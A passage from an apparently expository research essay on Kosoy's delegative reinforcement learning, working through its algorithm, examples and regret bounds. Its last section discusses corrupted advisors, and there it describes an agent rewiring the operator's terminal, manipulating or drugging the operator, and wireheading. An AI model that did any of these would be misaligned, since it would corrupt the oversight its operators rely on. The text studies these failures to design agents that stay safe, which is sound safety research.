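Sampling prevents the Bayesian paranoia described earlier, in which an agent settles for a safe but mediocre action forever. A sampling agent never picks $c$, because $c$ is not the best action under either hypothesis. Without the check that comes later in the loop, though, it would act on the hypothesis it drew and fall into the trap half the time.

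The agent keeps each hypothesis for $T$ steps because, if it drew a new one on every step, it might never follow a plan for long enough to test it. Suppose the agent is in the middle of a corridor with no dangers and a prize at one end, either 10 steps to the left or 10 to the right. If it redraws on every step, it wanders at random and takes 100 steps on average to reach either end. If it keeps its hypothesis for 10 steps, it reaches an end in 10. The intervals are only for planning, and the environment does not reset between them, so an agent that enters a trap in one interval is still trapped in the next.

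**Checking the action.** The agent looks up what each live hypothesis predicts about the advisor, without asking the advisor at this point. If every live hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking the action, the action is safe as long as one of those hypotheses is true, because a sane advisor never takes a fatal action. If any live hypothesis gives the advisor no chance of taking it, the agent delegates.

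The agent's choice among optimal actions matters here because two actions can be equally good under a hypothesis even if the advisor only ever takes one of them. For each hypothesis, the algorithm fixes in advance an optimal action that the advisor takes with probability above $\epsilon$, so a hypothesis never blocks the action chosen for it.

Kosoy's 2017 post treats the check as a separate routine that can be applied to any rule for proposing actions, such as posterior sampling. The routine keeps the number of delegations small whichever rule it filters.

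**When the sampled hypothesis has dropped out**, the agent has no plan for the rest of the interval. It takes any action that passes the check, and delegates only if none does. It samples a new hypothesis at the start of the next interval.

After each update, the agent discards any hypothesis whose probability is below $\eta$ by setting that probability to zero. If $\eta < 1/N$, at least one hypothesis always remains. If the agent later observes something that all the remaining hypotheses rule out, it must have discarded the true one. The proof holds whatever the agent does in that case.

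### A run of the example

Let the true hypothesis be 1, and let $T$ be 3. One possible run looks like this:

| Step | Sampled hypothesis | Planned action | What happens | Probability of hypothesis 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1 | $a$ | The agent delegates and the advisor takes $c$ each time | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | $b$ | The agent delegates and the advisor takes $c$ | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | $b$ | The agent delegates and the advisor takes $a$ | 100% |
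| 6 | 2, now ruled out | none | The agent takes $a$ or $c$ by itself | 100% |
| 7 onwards | 1 | $a$ | The agent takes $a$ by itself | 100% |

On the first five steps the agent could have taken $c$ by itself, since $c$ passes the check under both hypotheses. It delegates because one of $a$ and $b$ is better than $c$, and it has not yet identified which. At this stage it makes no difference whether the agent plans to take $a$ or $b$, because either plan fails the check and the advisor's answer is equally informative.

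The advisor takes the right action on one delegation in ten, so the agent delegates 10 times on average. About one run in a hundred needs more than 44 delegations. On average, nine delegations end in the middling state, each losing 0.5 units of reward, and the last one leads to the good state. The expected loss is therefore about 4.5 units.

With $T=3$, step 6 can add at most about 0.27 to this on average. If the agent had sampled the wrong hypothesis when the advisor revealed the right action, the agent may take $c$ until the interval ends.

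### How the agent compares with its advisor

With $\gamma=0.999$, the horizon is 1,000 steps and the most that any policy can earn is about 1,000 units. Ignoring the small extra loss at the end of the interval, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Policy | Normalized regret | Reward lost, in units |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate until the advisor takes $a$ or $b$, then repeat that action | 0.0045 | 4.5 |
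| Always delegate | 0.45 | 450 |
| Always take $c$ | 0.5 | 500 |
| Guess between $a$ and $b$ | about 0.5 | about 500 |

The agent loses about a hundredth of what its advisor would lose by making every decision. Its total loss stays at 4.5 units however long the horizon is. With a horizon of a million steps, its normalized regret falls to 0.0000045, while an agent that always delegates still has a normalized regret of 0.45.

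The agent can do so much better because it needs very little from the advisor. It already knows that the good state is worth reaching. It only has to see the right action once, and the advisor's preference for $c$ doesn't matter to it. Even so, the advisor must take the right action often enough for the agent to see it early in the run. The table shows how the result at $\gamma=0.999$ depends on this:

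| Probability that the advisor takes the right action | Agent's regret | Regret from always delegating |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.0045 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 0.045 | 0.49 |
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the last row the agent waits about 1,000 steps on average, which is its whole horizon. If the advisor never took the right action, the agent would delegate forever and do no better than $c$. The requirement that the advisor take the right action with probability above $\epsilon$ rules this case out. If the live hypotheses include the true one, the agent never takes an action that the advisor would never take in the same state, though it may combine the advisor's actions far more effectively than the advisor does.

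However, the agent does not have to see the advisor act in every state. Suppose the agent works in 100 rooms instead of one, and under each hypothesis the same action is right in all of them. One sighting in one room then shows the agent the right action in all 100 rooms. If the right action can instead vary independently from room to room, there are $2^{100}$ hypotheses, and the agent learns nothing about one room from another. It then needs about ten delegations in each room, or 1,000 altogether.

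### Calculated risks

The threshold $\eta$ had no effect in the example, because the probability of the wrong hypothesis went straight from 50% to zero. Usually evidence builds up gradually. We can show this by adding a lamp to the example that shows green or red at random on each step. The lamp is green 60% of the time under hypothesis 1 and 40% of the time under hypothesis 2. Each green light then multiplies the odds in favour of hypothesis 1 by 1.5, and each red light divides them by 1.5.

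The probability of hypothesis 2 never reaches exactly zero, however long the agent watches the lamp. Without the threshold, hypothesis 2 would block $a$ even at a probability of one in a trillion, and the agent would have to keep delegating until the advisor happened to take $a$ or $b$. Kosoy discards unlikely hypotheses so that the agent can take calculated risks.

The designer may choose $\eta$ and $T$ freely. To obtain the regret bound, the proof sets them to

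$$\eta=\left(\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\ln N\,\left(\frac1\epsilon+|A|\right)(\bar\tau+1)}{N^2}\right)^{1/4},\qquad T\approx\left(\frac{(\bar\tau+1)^3}{(1-\gamma)\,N^2\,\ln N\,\left(\frac1\epsilon+|A|\right)}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $\bar\tau$ measures how much reward a recoverable mistake can cost, averaged over the hypotheses. In the example $\bar\tau$ is 0.5, the price of one visit to the middling state. With $\epsilon$ close to 0.1, the formulas give the following values:

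| Horizon | $T$ | $\eta$ | Lead of green over red at which the agent drops hypothesis 2 | Chance that hypothesis 2 is true at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 3 | 0.24 | 3 | 23% |
| 1,000,000 steps | 17 | 0.043 | 8 | 3.8% |

A longer horizon makes the agent more cautious, as in DIRL. But at 1,000 steps, an agent that relies on the lamp accepts a 23% chance of losing everything, even though ten more delegations would reduce the value by less than half a percent. That risk is far too high, and the 3.8% chance at a million steps is also too high. The formulas balance the terms of a worst-case bound over all environments that meet the conditions, and anyone who knew this task would choose a much smaller $\eta$.

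Both parameters depend on $\gamma$, so the designer must fix the horizon before the run starts. Kosoy therefore calls the algorithm "not anytime". An agent set up for 1,000 steps but run for a million would keep the looser threshold chosen for the shorter run.

### Why the zero has to be exact

The check compares the advisor's probability with exactly zero, so it can fail when that probability is only slightly above zero. Suppose in 1,000 delegations the advisor takes the fatal action once, the right action 100 times and $c$ the rest of the time.

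If the agent's hypotheses still describe a perfectly safe advisor, the damage is modest. The advisor takes the fatal action before the right one in about 1% of runs, and the regret rises from 0.0045 to about 0.014.

Now suppose the designer corrects the hypotheses to include the 0.1% error rate. Every action then has a positive probability under both hypotheses, so the check blocks nothing. On its first step the agent draws a hypothesis, takes $a$ or $b$ without delegating, and falls into the trap half the time. Its regret is about 0.5, even though its description of the advisor is now more accurate.

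Raising the cutoff from zero to 1% would fix the check in this example, because the cutoff would fall between the rate of the advisor's errors (0.1%) and the rate at which the advisor takes the right action (10%). This works only if the designer knows that such a gap exists, and the 2019 theorem does not cover an advisor who makes fatal errors with any nonzero probability.

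## How the regret bound is proved and how strong it is

In the three-action example, the agent lost 4.5 units of reward however long it ran. Kosoy's 2019 theorem covers every finite set of hypotheses that meets its conditions, so its guarantee is much weaker. The share of reward lost still goes to zero as the horizon grows, but only at the rate of the fourth root of $1-\gamma$.

### The theorem and its corollary

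The theorem takes $N\ge2$ hypotheses, each with an $\epsilon$-sane advisor. The designer picks any probability threshold $\eta$ and any interval length $T$. The discount factor must be close enough to 1 that lengthening the horizon further would not change which actions are optimal under any hypothesis. (If a large prize is 500 steps away and a small one is nearby, the horizon has to be long enough to make the walk worthwhile.)

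Let $\mathrm{Reg}^k$ be the agent's normalized regret when hypothesis $k$ is true. Kosoy proves that the average over the hypotheses satisfies

$$\frac1N\sum_k \mathrm{Reg}^k\;\le\;C\left(N\eta+\frac{\bar\tau}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{n\,\eta}}+\Big(\frac1\epsilon+|A|\Big)\frac{T\ln N}{n\,\eta^2}\right).$$

$C$ is a constant that is the same for all environments, and $n=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the horizon. A second inequality limits $D$, the number of delegations in the whole infinite run. For every number $K$,

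$$\frac1N\sum_k \Pr{}^k[D>K]\;\le\;C\left(\eta N+\frac{\ln N}{K\eta}\Big(\frac1\epsilon+|A|\Big)\right).$$

The cost of a recoverable mistake, $\bar\tau$, is the average over the hypotheses of a number $\tau$, the steepest slope of any state's optimal value as a function of $\gamma$. Kosoy relates $\tau$ to how quickly the optimal policy settles into a routine. If the policy's distance from its routine after $m$ steps is at most $F\lambda^m$, and the routine repeats every $P$ steps at most, then

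$$\tau\le F\,\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}+P.$$

A robot that circles through 12 stations has $P=12$ and needs no time to settle, so it loses at most about 12 units by being at the wrong point in the loop.

The corollary inserts the values of $\eta$ and $T$ given in the previous section. It then holds for each hypothesis separately:

$$\mathrm{Reg}^k< C\,\Xi\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4},\qquad \Xi=\left(N^6\ln N\Big(\frac1\epsilon+|A|\Big)(\bar\tau+1)\right)^{1/4}.$$

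The bound requires $1-\gamma$ to be at most $\frac{(\bar\tau+1)^3}{N^2\ln N}\min(\epsilon,1/|A|)$, so that the formula for $T$ gives at least one step. The bound on the share of reward lost is of order $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the horizon, so the bound on the total reward lost is of order $n^{3/4}$. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the share falls by a factor of 10 and the bound on the total rises by a factor of 1,000.

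The corollary also gives

$$\Pr{}^k[D>K]\;\le\;C\left(\Xi\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4}+\frac1K\left(\frac{N^6(\ln N)^3}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac1\epsilon+|A|\Big)^3\right)^{1/4}\right),$$

so the number of delegations is of order $n^{1/4}$, and the same 10,000-fold longer horizon allows ten times as many. Kosoy limits a probability here and not an average. In the unlikely case that the agent drops the true hypothesis, nothing in the proof limits how often it delegates afterwards.

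Michael Cohen commented under Kosoy's October 2017 post that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. That would make the theorem pointless, because such MDPs have no traps. But the passage that worried Cohen assumes only that the agent can reach every state from the initial one. The theorem applies to the three-action example, where the agent can reach the trap but cannot leave it.

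### Safe actions keep the long-run value

Suppose for now that the agent never drops the true hypothesis. The check and the advisor's sanity then ensure that every action is safe, whether the agent or the advisor chose it.

Let $V^0(s)$ be the long-run value of state $s$, the limit of its optimal value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A safe action leaves the expected $V^0$ unchanged. If even the best action in some state carries a 5% risk of ruin, that action still counts as safe.

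Kosoy can now cut the run into intervals of $T$ steps and treat each one almost separately. The proof compares the agent with a rival that copies it up to the start of an interval and then switches to the optimal policy. During the interval the agent may collect less reward than the rival, and it may also finish in a worse state. The second loss is small because both finish with the same expected $V^0$, and the value of a state at discount factor $\gamma$ differs from its $V^0$ by at most $\tau(1-\gamma)$. A worse final state therefore lowers normalized value by at most $2\tau(1-\gamma)$, or $2\tau$ units. About $1/((1-\gamma)T)$ intervals matter, so these losses add up to at most about $2\tau/T$, which accounts for the term $\bar\tau/T$ in the theorem.

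The agent is again compared with a policy that inherits the effects of all the agent's past mistakes. This made episodic regret misleading earlier, but the comparison is fair here because none of those mistakes was irreversible. In the three-action example, the agent at worst ends an interval in the middling state, one step from the good one.

The remaining loss within the interval comes from delegating and from planning under a wrong hypothesis. To separate the two, Kosoy introduces an intermediate agent that always samples the true hypothesis from the start of the interval onwards but still delegates whenever the check fails. This agent does worse than the optimal rival only because it delegates, and the real agent does worse than the intermediate one only because it sometimes plans under a wrong hypothesis.

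### How many times the agent can delegate

As in DIRL, the agent can gain at most $\ln N$ of information in total, so it can't delegate many times if each delegation supplies at least some fixed amount.

When the agent delegates, it usually has a planned action that failed the check. The sampled hypothesis gives the advisor a probability above $\epsilon$ of taking that action, while at least one other live hypothesis gives it no chance. Each of these hypotheses has a probability of at least $\eta$, because the agent has dropped all the less likely ones. Now take the advisor's probability of choosing the planned action, averaged over the live hypotheses. If the average is high, the hypotheses that rule the action out differ noticeably from it. If the average is low, the ones that put the action above $\epsilon$ do. Kosoy sets the dividing line where both cases are equally informative, and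 finds that the advisor's choice carries at least

$$\eta\,\ln\!\left(1+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{\frac1\epsilon-1}\right)$$

of information, which is close to $\eta\epsilon/e$ when $\epsilon$ is small. The agent also delegates when the sampled hypothesis has dropped out and no action passes the check. In that case, whatever the advisor does is impossible under some live hypothesis, so the agent can rule that hypothesis out.

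Dividing $\ln N$ by the minimum gives a cap on the expected number of delegations:

$$\mathrm{E}[D]\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\ln\!\left(1+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{\frac1\epsilon-1}\right)}.$$

We can check this on the three-action example, where the initial uncertainty is $\ln2\approx0.693$ and one delegation in ten removes all of it. The others remove nothing, so a delegation yields $0.1\ln2\approx0.069$ on average, and the agent needs

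$$\frac{\ln 2}{0.1\,\ln 2}=10$$

of them, the same number that direct calculation gave. The general formula with $\eta=1/2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$ guarantees only 0.019 per delegation, which allows about 36. (Both hypotheses in the example keep a probability of one half until one of them disappears, hence the value of $\eta$.) Being wrong by a factor of less than four is respectable for a formula that takes only $N$, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ into account.

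Without the threshold $\eta$ there would be no cap, just as in DIRL.

To turn the cap into a loss of reward, Kosoy writes off all $T$ steps of any interval in which a delegation occurs. There is a further complication, because the cap applies to the real agent and the loss in question is that of the intermediate agent, which might delegate more often. But the real agent samples the true hypothesis with probability at least $\eta$ in each interval, so the intermediate agent can delegate at most $1/\eta$ times as often. The total is of order

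$$T\times\frac1\eta\times\frac{\ln N}{\eta\epsilon}$$

units of reward, and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives the last term of the theorem. (The number of actions enters there because the information inequality needs $\epsilon$ to be smaller than $1/|A|$.)

### What the agent learns from rewards

An agent that plans under a wrong hypothesis loses reward, but it also learns from the rewards it gets. Let $\Delta$ be the average reward per step the agent would have earned in an interval by sampling the true hypothesis, minus what it earns on average by sampling from its beliefs. Kosoy shows that during the interval the agent gains at least $2\eta\Delta^2$ of information about which hypothesis is true.

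To see why, suppose that the rewards from each plan looked the same whichever hypothesis was true. Every plan would then earn as much as it would if its own hypothesis were correct, so sampling the wrong hypothesis would lose nothing. A loss is therefore possible only when rewards differ between hypotheses, and in that case the rewards are evidence about which hypothesis is true. The square comes from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how far apart two averages can be when the information separating them is small.

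Suppose an agent has two levers, one of which pays out 60% of the time and the other 40%, and it considers both arrangements equally likely. It would earn an average of 0.6 per pull by sampling the true arrangement and earns 0.5 by sampling at random, so $\Delta=0.1$. By the inequality, a pull yields at least 0.010 of information, and the actual amount is 0.020.

Since the total information is at most $\ln N$, the squares of the losses over all intervals add up to at most $\ln N/(2\eta)$. For a given sum of squares, the losses themselves add up to most when they are all equal. Spread over the $1/((1-\gamma)T)$ intervals that matter, the average loss is then at most

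$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,T\ln N}{2\eta}},$$

which accounts for the square root in the theorem.

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy had already used this link between loss and information to analyse Thompson sampling on slot machines. Kosoy found the link independently and acknowledged in *Entropic Regret I*, a post on regret bounds for ordinary learners, that they had found it first. Lu and Van Roy (2019) applied the same idea to several other kinds of environment, including finite MDPs, but without an advisor.

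### The price of dropping hypotheses

The information argument requires the agent's beliefs to be its exact posterior, which they no longer are once the agent sets a small probability to zero. Kosoy gets around this by imagining an environment with an extra signal that reveals the true hypothesis whenever the agent is about to drop it. If no signal comes, the agent can infer that the hypotheses it is about to drop are false, so setting their probabilities to zero is the correct update. Everything above holds in this imaginary environment.

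A real run is identical to an imaginary one until the agent drops the true hypothesis. The probability that it does so is at most $(N-1)\eta$, by the same counting argument as in DIRL. Since regret never exceeds 1, the real agent's regret exceeds the imaginary agent's by at most $(N-1)\eta$, which gives the term $\eta N$.

### Balancing the four terms

A large $\eta$ makes it more likely that the agent drops the truth. A small one makes delegation expensive, since the last term has $\eta^2$ in its denominator. Long intervals reduce the loss from poor final states but raise the price of each delegation. To find the best compromise, let $\eta$ shrink like some power of $1-\gamma$ and let $T$ grow like another. Each term then shrinks like a power of its own, and the smallest of the four exponents determines how fast the whole bound falls:

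| $\eta$ | $T$ | Dropping the truth | Final states | Wrong plans | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ | $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| $(1-\gamma)^{1/8}$ | $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ | 1/8 | 1/4 | 5/16 | 1/2 |
| $(1-\gamma)^{1/3}$ | $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/24 | 1/12 |
| $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ | $(1-\gamma)^{-1/2}$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |

The first row shows Kosoy's choice, which makes all four exponents equal. In the last row, the delegation term doesn't shrink, so the bound guarantees nothing.

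The exponent of $3/4$ is slightly worse than in DIRL, where the soft maximizer gave a regret of order $t^{2/3}$. Over a million steps, $n^{3/4}$ is about 31,600 and $n^{2/3}$ is 10,000. Kosoy does not prove that $n^{3/4}$ is the best possible rate for DRL.

### The bound in numbers

For the three-action example, $N=2$, $\epsilon\approx0.1$, $|A|=3$ and $\bar\tau=0.5$, so $\Xi\approx5.4$. (This number and the rest of the figures here are not in Kosoy's paper. They follow from its formulas by direct calculation.) The paper leaves $C$ unspecified, although an earlier post by Kosoy, *more precise regret bound for drl*, points out that one can make the constant explicit. Keeping track of the constants in each step of the 2019 proof gives

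$$\frac1N\sum_k \mathrm{Reg}^k\le(N-1)\eta+\frac{2\bar\tau}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2n\,\eta}}+\frac{T\ln N}{n\,\eta^2\ln\!\left(1+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{\frac1\epsilon-1}\right)}$$

for $\eta<1/N$ and $\epsilon<1/|A|$. The two hypotheses in the example are mirror images, so this average is also the bound for each of them.

| Horizon | Corollary with $C=1$ | Bound with explicit constants | Actual regret |
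|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.96 | 1.6 | 0.0045 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.0000045 |
| 100,000,000 steps | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.000000045 |

Regret can't exceed 1, so at a horizon of 1,000 steps the bound barely restricts regret with $C=1$ and doesn't restrict it at all with the explicit constants. At 100 million steps the bound is informative but extremely loose. The agent loses 4.5 units, and the bound allows a loss of 9 million.

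Most of the gap comes from delegation. At the longest horizon in the table, where $\eta$ is 0.0136 and $T$ is 55, the proof allows for 1,345 delegations and a loss of about 4,100 units from each. The agent actually delegates 10 times and loses an average of 0.45 units each time. The larger figure can be reasonable in general, because in some environments one careless action by the advisor ruins a plan that takes a whole interval to carry out, but in the example such a mistake loses only one step.

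The guarantee on delegations looks better in practical terms. With $C=1$ and a horizon of 100 million steps, the corollary gives a 90% chance that the agent delegates at most about 32,000 times, or about once every 3,000 steps. An operator might accept that workload, though it is still thousands of times more than the agent needs.

### The number of hypotheses

The bound depends mildly on the quality of the advisor. If the advisor takes the right action 0.1% of the time instead of 10%, $\Xi$ triples. The bound depends far more on the number of hypotheses, because $\Xi$ contains $N^{3/2}$. If the number of hypotheses doubles, the horizon has to be more than 64 times as long to keep the bound the same.

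With 100 hypotheses and the other values unchanged, $\Xi$ is about 3,100. Even with $C=1$, the corollary's bound is vacuous until $1-\gamma$ falls to about $10^{-14}$. For an agent that makes one decision per second, that is a horizon of nearly 3 million years.

A large part of this comes from demanding a guarantee for every hypothesis. If the average regret over 100 hypotheses is 0.01, the agent may be doing perfectly under 99 of them and losing everything under the last. The corollary therefore multiplies the average by $N$ to get a bound that holds under each hypothesis. Someone who accepts the agent's prior, and so cares only about the average, can leave out that factor. The bound then becomes informative at a horizon of about 900,000 steps, or about ten days at one decision per second. I think this is the fairer measure of the theorem's strength for a designer who trusts the prior, although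 it still allows large losses if the true environment is one in which the agent does badly.

Neither version gives a useful bound when the hypotheses come from ordinary numerical uncertainty. If the agent doesn't know ten transition probabilities and considers 100 possible values for each, it has $10^{20}$ hypotheses. With the other values unchanged, the average bound is then uninformative below about $10^{43}$ steps. Yet about 100,000 observations are enough to estimate ten probabilities to within about a percentage point. The proof treats the hypotheses as an unstructured list, so it doesn't use the fact that one observation of a transition is evidence about many of them at once.

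In the 2019 paper, Kosoy acknowledges that $\gamma$ must be fixed in advance and that the analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. The paper leaves bounds in terms of the number of states and actions to future work. The October 2017 post shows that a countably infinite list of hypotheses is learnable, but it gives no rate. In *Entropic Regret I*, Kosoy calls the assumption of a finite list too restrictive. The usual alternative in reinforcement learning is to allow all possible transition probabilities on a given set of states, but this seems too coarse to Kosoy because an intelligent agent should expect patterns and favour simple hypotheses.

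### Attempts at a better bound

*Entropic Regret I* replaces the number of hypotheses in the regret bound with the entropy of the prior, which measures how uncertain the agent is. If one of 1,000 hypotheses has a probability of 99% and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.13, compared with $\ln1000\approx6.9$ for a uniform prior. The new bound also depends on a "prediction dimension", roughly the largest number of consecutive observations that can each still surprise the agent. It covers only deterministic environments without traps.

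In a later post, *dimensional regret without resets*, Kosoy allows random transitions and obtains a normalized regret of order $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor and the constants, the regret over a million steps is about 1,000 units instead of 31,600. The bound depends on measures of how complex the hypothesis class is, and it can remain finite when the class is infinite. The example with ten unknown probabilities needs a bound of this kind.

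The agent in that post has no advisor, though, and the environment must satisfy a stricter condition than having only safe actions. Long-run value must be the same in every state, so that even bad luck cannot reduce it. Kosoy aimed to extend the bound to DRL and noted that the stricter condition on the environment would become a stricter condition on the advisor. No DRL version seems to have followed.

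*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) weakens a different assumption, realizability. Each hypothesis allows a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and the distribution at each step can be any member of that set, even one chosen to hurt the learner. Realizability is then much easier to satisfy, because the true environment no longer has to match one hypothesis exactly. The paper covers online decisions in general and does not address delegation.

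The main advance on regret for agents that ask for help came from other researchers. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves sublinear regret in any MDP, including those with irreversible losses, without assuming a finite list of hypotheses.

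## Theorems that allow for a corrupted advisor or a danger already under way

The theorems so far assume that the advisor's choices stay informative and, in DRL, that the reward signal stays accurate. A capable agent could make either assumption false. Kosoy calls a state corrupt if the advisor's actions or the reward signal no longer reflect the intended goal there. In 2017 Kosoy extended both settings to environments with corrupt states, and then to environments where a catastrophe may happen unless someone prevents it.

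### How corruption happens

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists three ways the operator's advice can be corrupted. The agent may sabotage the channel that carries the operator's choices (often called wireheading), it may manipulate the operator, or another entity may take the operator's place. For example, a warehouse robot that delegates through a terminal could rewire it so that every message reads "stay idle", or persuade the operator that the owner wants the robot idle. An intruder could also use the terminal to send messages in the operator's place.

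A learner can end up in such a state by accident. If a faulty sensor makes a storeroom look more rewarding than it is, an agent that maximizes the sensor's reading will go there, and each further reading will seem to confirm the choice. A DIRL agent doesn't observe rewards, but it treats the advisor's actions as evidence about the goal. If none of its hypotheses allow for corruption, it treats a manipulated advisor's actions as reliable evidence too, and asking more often makes it more confident of the wrong goal.

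An agent may also have an incentive to influence the evidence it learns from. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, studies agents that learn a reward function while optimizing for it. Such an agent can influence its evidence about the reward function, and it would score higher with an easy goal than with a hard one.

### An advisor who fears the worst

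In DIRL, Kosoy represents corruption as an event $C$ that can't be undone. The event is "avoidable" if some family of policies, one for each horizon $t$, does the following:

- It loses a share of value that goes to zero as $t$ grows.
- The probability that $C$ occurs within the first $D(t)$ steps also goes to zero, for some $D(t)$ that grows faster than $t$.

So it must be possible to stay uncorrupted for much longer than the horizon and still get nearly all the value. Steps after $D(t)$ hardly matter. With $D=5t$, for example, they carry only $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, of the total weight. But if an intruder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over the terminal on every step, whatever the agent does, the takeover is not avoidable, because it is almost certain to happen over a long enough horizon.

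The advisor must also be strongly averse to the event. Kosoy defines a modified reward $r^C$, which equals the true reward $r$ until $C$ occurs and then stays constant at the lowest value that any policy could obtain from that point. The advisor is $\beta$-rational if it satisfies the earlier inequality, with $r^C$ in place of $r$, until it becomes corrupt, after which it may do anything. Before it is corrupted, it therefore acts as if the agent would do as much harm as possible after any corruption.

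Suppose the horizon is 8,000 steps, $\beta$ is 400 and the best action has a value of 0.8. Another action corrupts the advisor, after which the worst policy would have a value of 0. Under the requirement, the advisor can take this action at most $e^{-320}$ times as often as the best one. Yet when the corruption happens, the agent may already know enough to notice it and continue without the advisor, with a value of 0.75. The true loss is then 0.05, and the ordinary inequality would allow a ratio of $e^{-20}$, or about 1 in 500 million. Kosoy concedes that the requirement is much too strong for this reason, and adds that an agent can usually beat the worst possible policy even with only its prior.

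The strong requirement makes the proof short. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy, then at long horizons

$$\mathrm{EU}^*_{r}\;\ge\;\mathrm{EU}^{\pi}_{r}\;\ge\;\mathrm{EU}^{\pi}_{r^C}\;\approx\;\mathrm{EU}^*_{r^C}\;\approx\;\mathrm{EU}^*_{r}.$$

The second inequality holds because what happens after corruption can't be worse than the worst case. The first approximation follows from applying the DIRL theorem to $r^C$. A corrupt advisor doesn't affect this step, since the modified reward is already fixed after corruption. The last approximation holds because $C$ is avoidable. Both ends of the chain are the same number, so the agent's true value must be close to the optimum.

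### An objection, and a definition without a boundary

A commenter on the post objected that almost any event without lasting harm counts as avoidable, such as being hit in the face with a brick before round 3. If $D$ is 1 at every horizon, a policy that walks into the brick on round 2 has still avoided it for $D$ steps. The objection assumes that $D$ may grow more slowly than the horizon, but the published definition requires it to grow faster, so a policy that meets the condition must dodge the brick with a probability that approaches 1.

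The objection still partly holds because the theorem bounds only the value the agent loses. It does not rule out a corruption after which even the worst policy would lose almost nothing.

*Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, which Kosoy posted on 30 November 2017, removes the need for a sharply defined event. It starts from the advisor's behaviour and works out what loss $L(h,a)$ this behaviour implies for each action:

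$$\alpha(a\mid h)=e^{-\beta L(h,a)}\max_b\alpha(b\mid h).$$

The advisor's favourite action has an implied loss of 0, and an action that the advisor never takes has an infinite one. Kosoy then requires that, at long horizons, every policy satisfies

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i e^{-i/t}L(h_i,a_i)\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i e^{-i/t}\big(V_t(h_i)-Q_t(h_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the regret of that policy. The old definition compared losses one action at a time, while this one compares totals, so an advisor may underrate some mistakes if it sufficiently overrated the earlier ones that led to them. In the extreme case of complete corruption, if the advisor can only be corrupted through an action that it would never take, the left-hand side is infinite for any policy that is sure to take that action, so the advisor's later behaviour doesn't matter.

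The advisor can also be partially corrupted. Suppose the horizon is 1,000 steps and a slightly corrupted advisor underrates the loss from each action by up to 0.0001, which is a tenth of a unit of reward. Over the whole horizon this adds up to about 0.1. The inequality still holds if the advisor overrated the loss from the action that led to the corruption by 0.1. With $\beta=200$, the advisor would have to take that action about 500 million times less often than its true loss would justify.

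The agent now delegates when every action's expected implied loss is too high. An action's expected loss is infinite if the advisor would never take that action under even one surviving hypothesis. This is close to the check that a DRL agent makes. The regret bound gains only one term, which covers any shortfall in the inequality and vanishes as the horizon grows.

### Corrupt states in DRL

A DRL agent observes its reward, so false readings are a separate danger. Suppose a robot starts in a hallway where the reward is 0.5 per step, next to rooms A and B. Its meter reads 1 in both rooms, but in one of them the sensor is broken and the true reward is 0. The robot has two hypotheses, one for each room that could have the broken sensor. If it picks a room at random, it loses half the value on average however long it runs, and it never discovers a mistake because the meter keeps reading 1.

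The advisor can supply the missing information. Kosoy calls an advisor locally $\epsilon$-sane if there is a set of uncorrupted states, including the initial one, in each of which four conditions hold:

1. No action that the advisor might take has any chance of leading to a corrupt state.
2. The advisor takes only actions that lose no long-run value.
3. With a probability above $\epsilon$, it takes a nearly optimal action.
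4. Some action that is even closer to optimal is certain to keep the agent among the uncorrupted states.

Conditions 2 and 3 are ordinary sanity, required only in uncorrupted states. Condition 4 means that corruption is never necessary for doing well. At $\gamma=0.999$, it allows only about a thousandth of the loss that condition 3 allows. It fails if, for example, the best plan includes giving the operator a drug that clouds their judgment for an hour.

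Hypotheses may disagree about which states are corrupt, but any two that both treat a history as uncorrupted must assign it the same reward, so that the agent can trust the reward it observes there.

Kosoy proves the regret bound by replacing all the corrupt states in each hypothesis with a single trap that gives a reward of 0, then running the usual algorithm on the altered hypotheses. In the robot example, the room with the broken sensor becomes the trap from the earlier three-action example. If the advisor is as mediocre as the one there, the robot's average loss is also the same.

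The bound is again of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. Locally sane advisors are sane in the altered environment because they never enter the new trap. The agent's true value is at least its value in the altered environment, since no real state has a reward below 0. Condition 4 ensures that deleting the corrupt states lowers the optimal value by at most order $1-\gamma$, which is small compared with the bound.

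Condition 1 is so strict about outside interference that no advisor would be locally sane if an intruder had a one-in-a-billion chance per step of reaching the terminal, whatever anyone did. Kosoy admits that the requirement is unrealistic for humans and that it defeats one of the main purposes of the research, since an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe doesn't need an AI to prevent one.

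### Dangers that the advisor cannot avert

If a catastrophe has a one in 10 million chance of striking on each step until somebody prevents it, every step of delay loses some long-run value in expectation. A sane advisor never loses long-run value, so it would have to follow the best possible plan from the first step. In November 2017, Kosoy relaxed this requirement by dividing the uncorrupted states into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is still possible, and safe ones, where the danger has passed.

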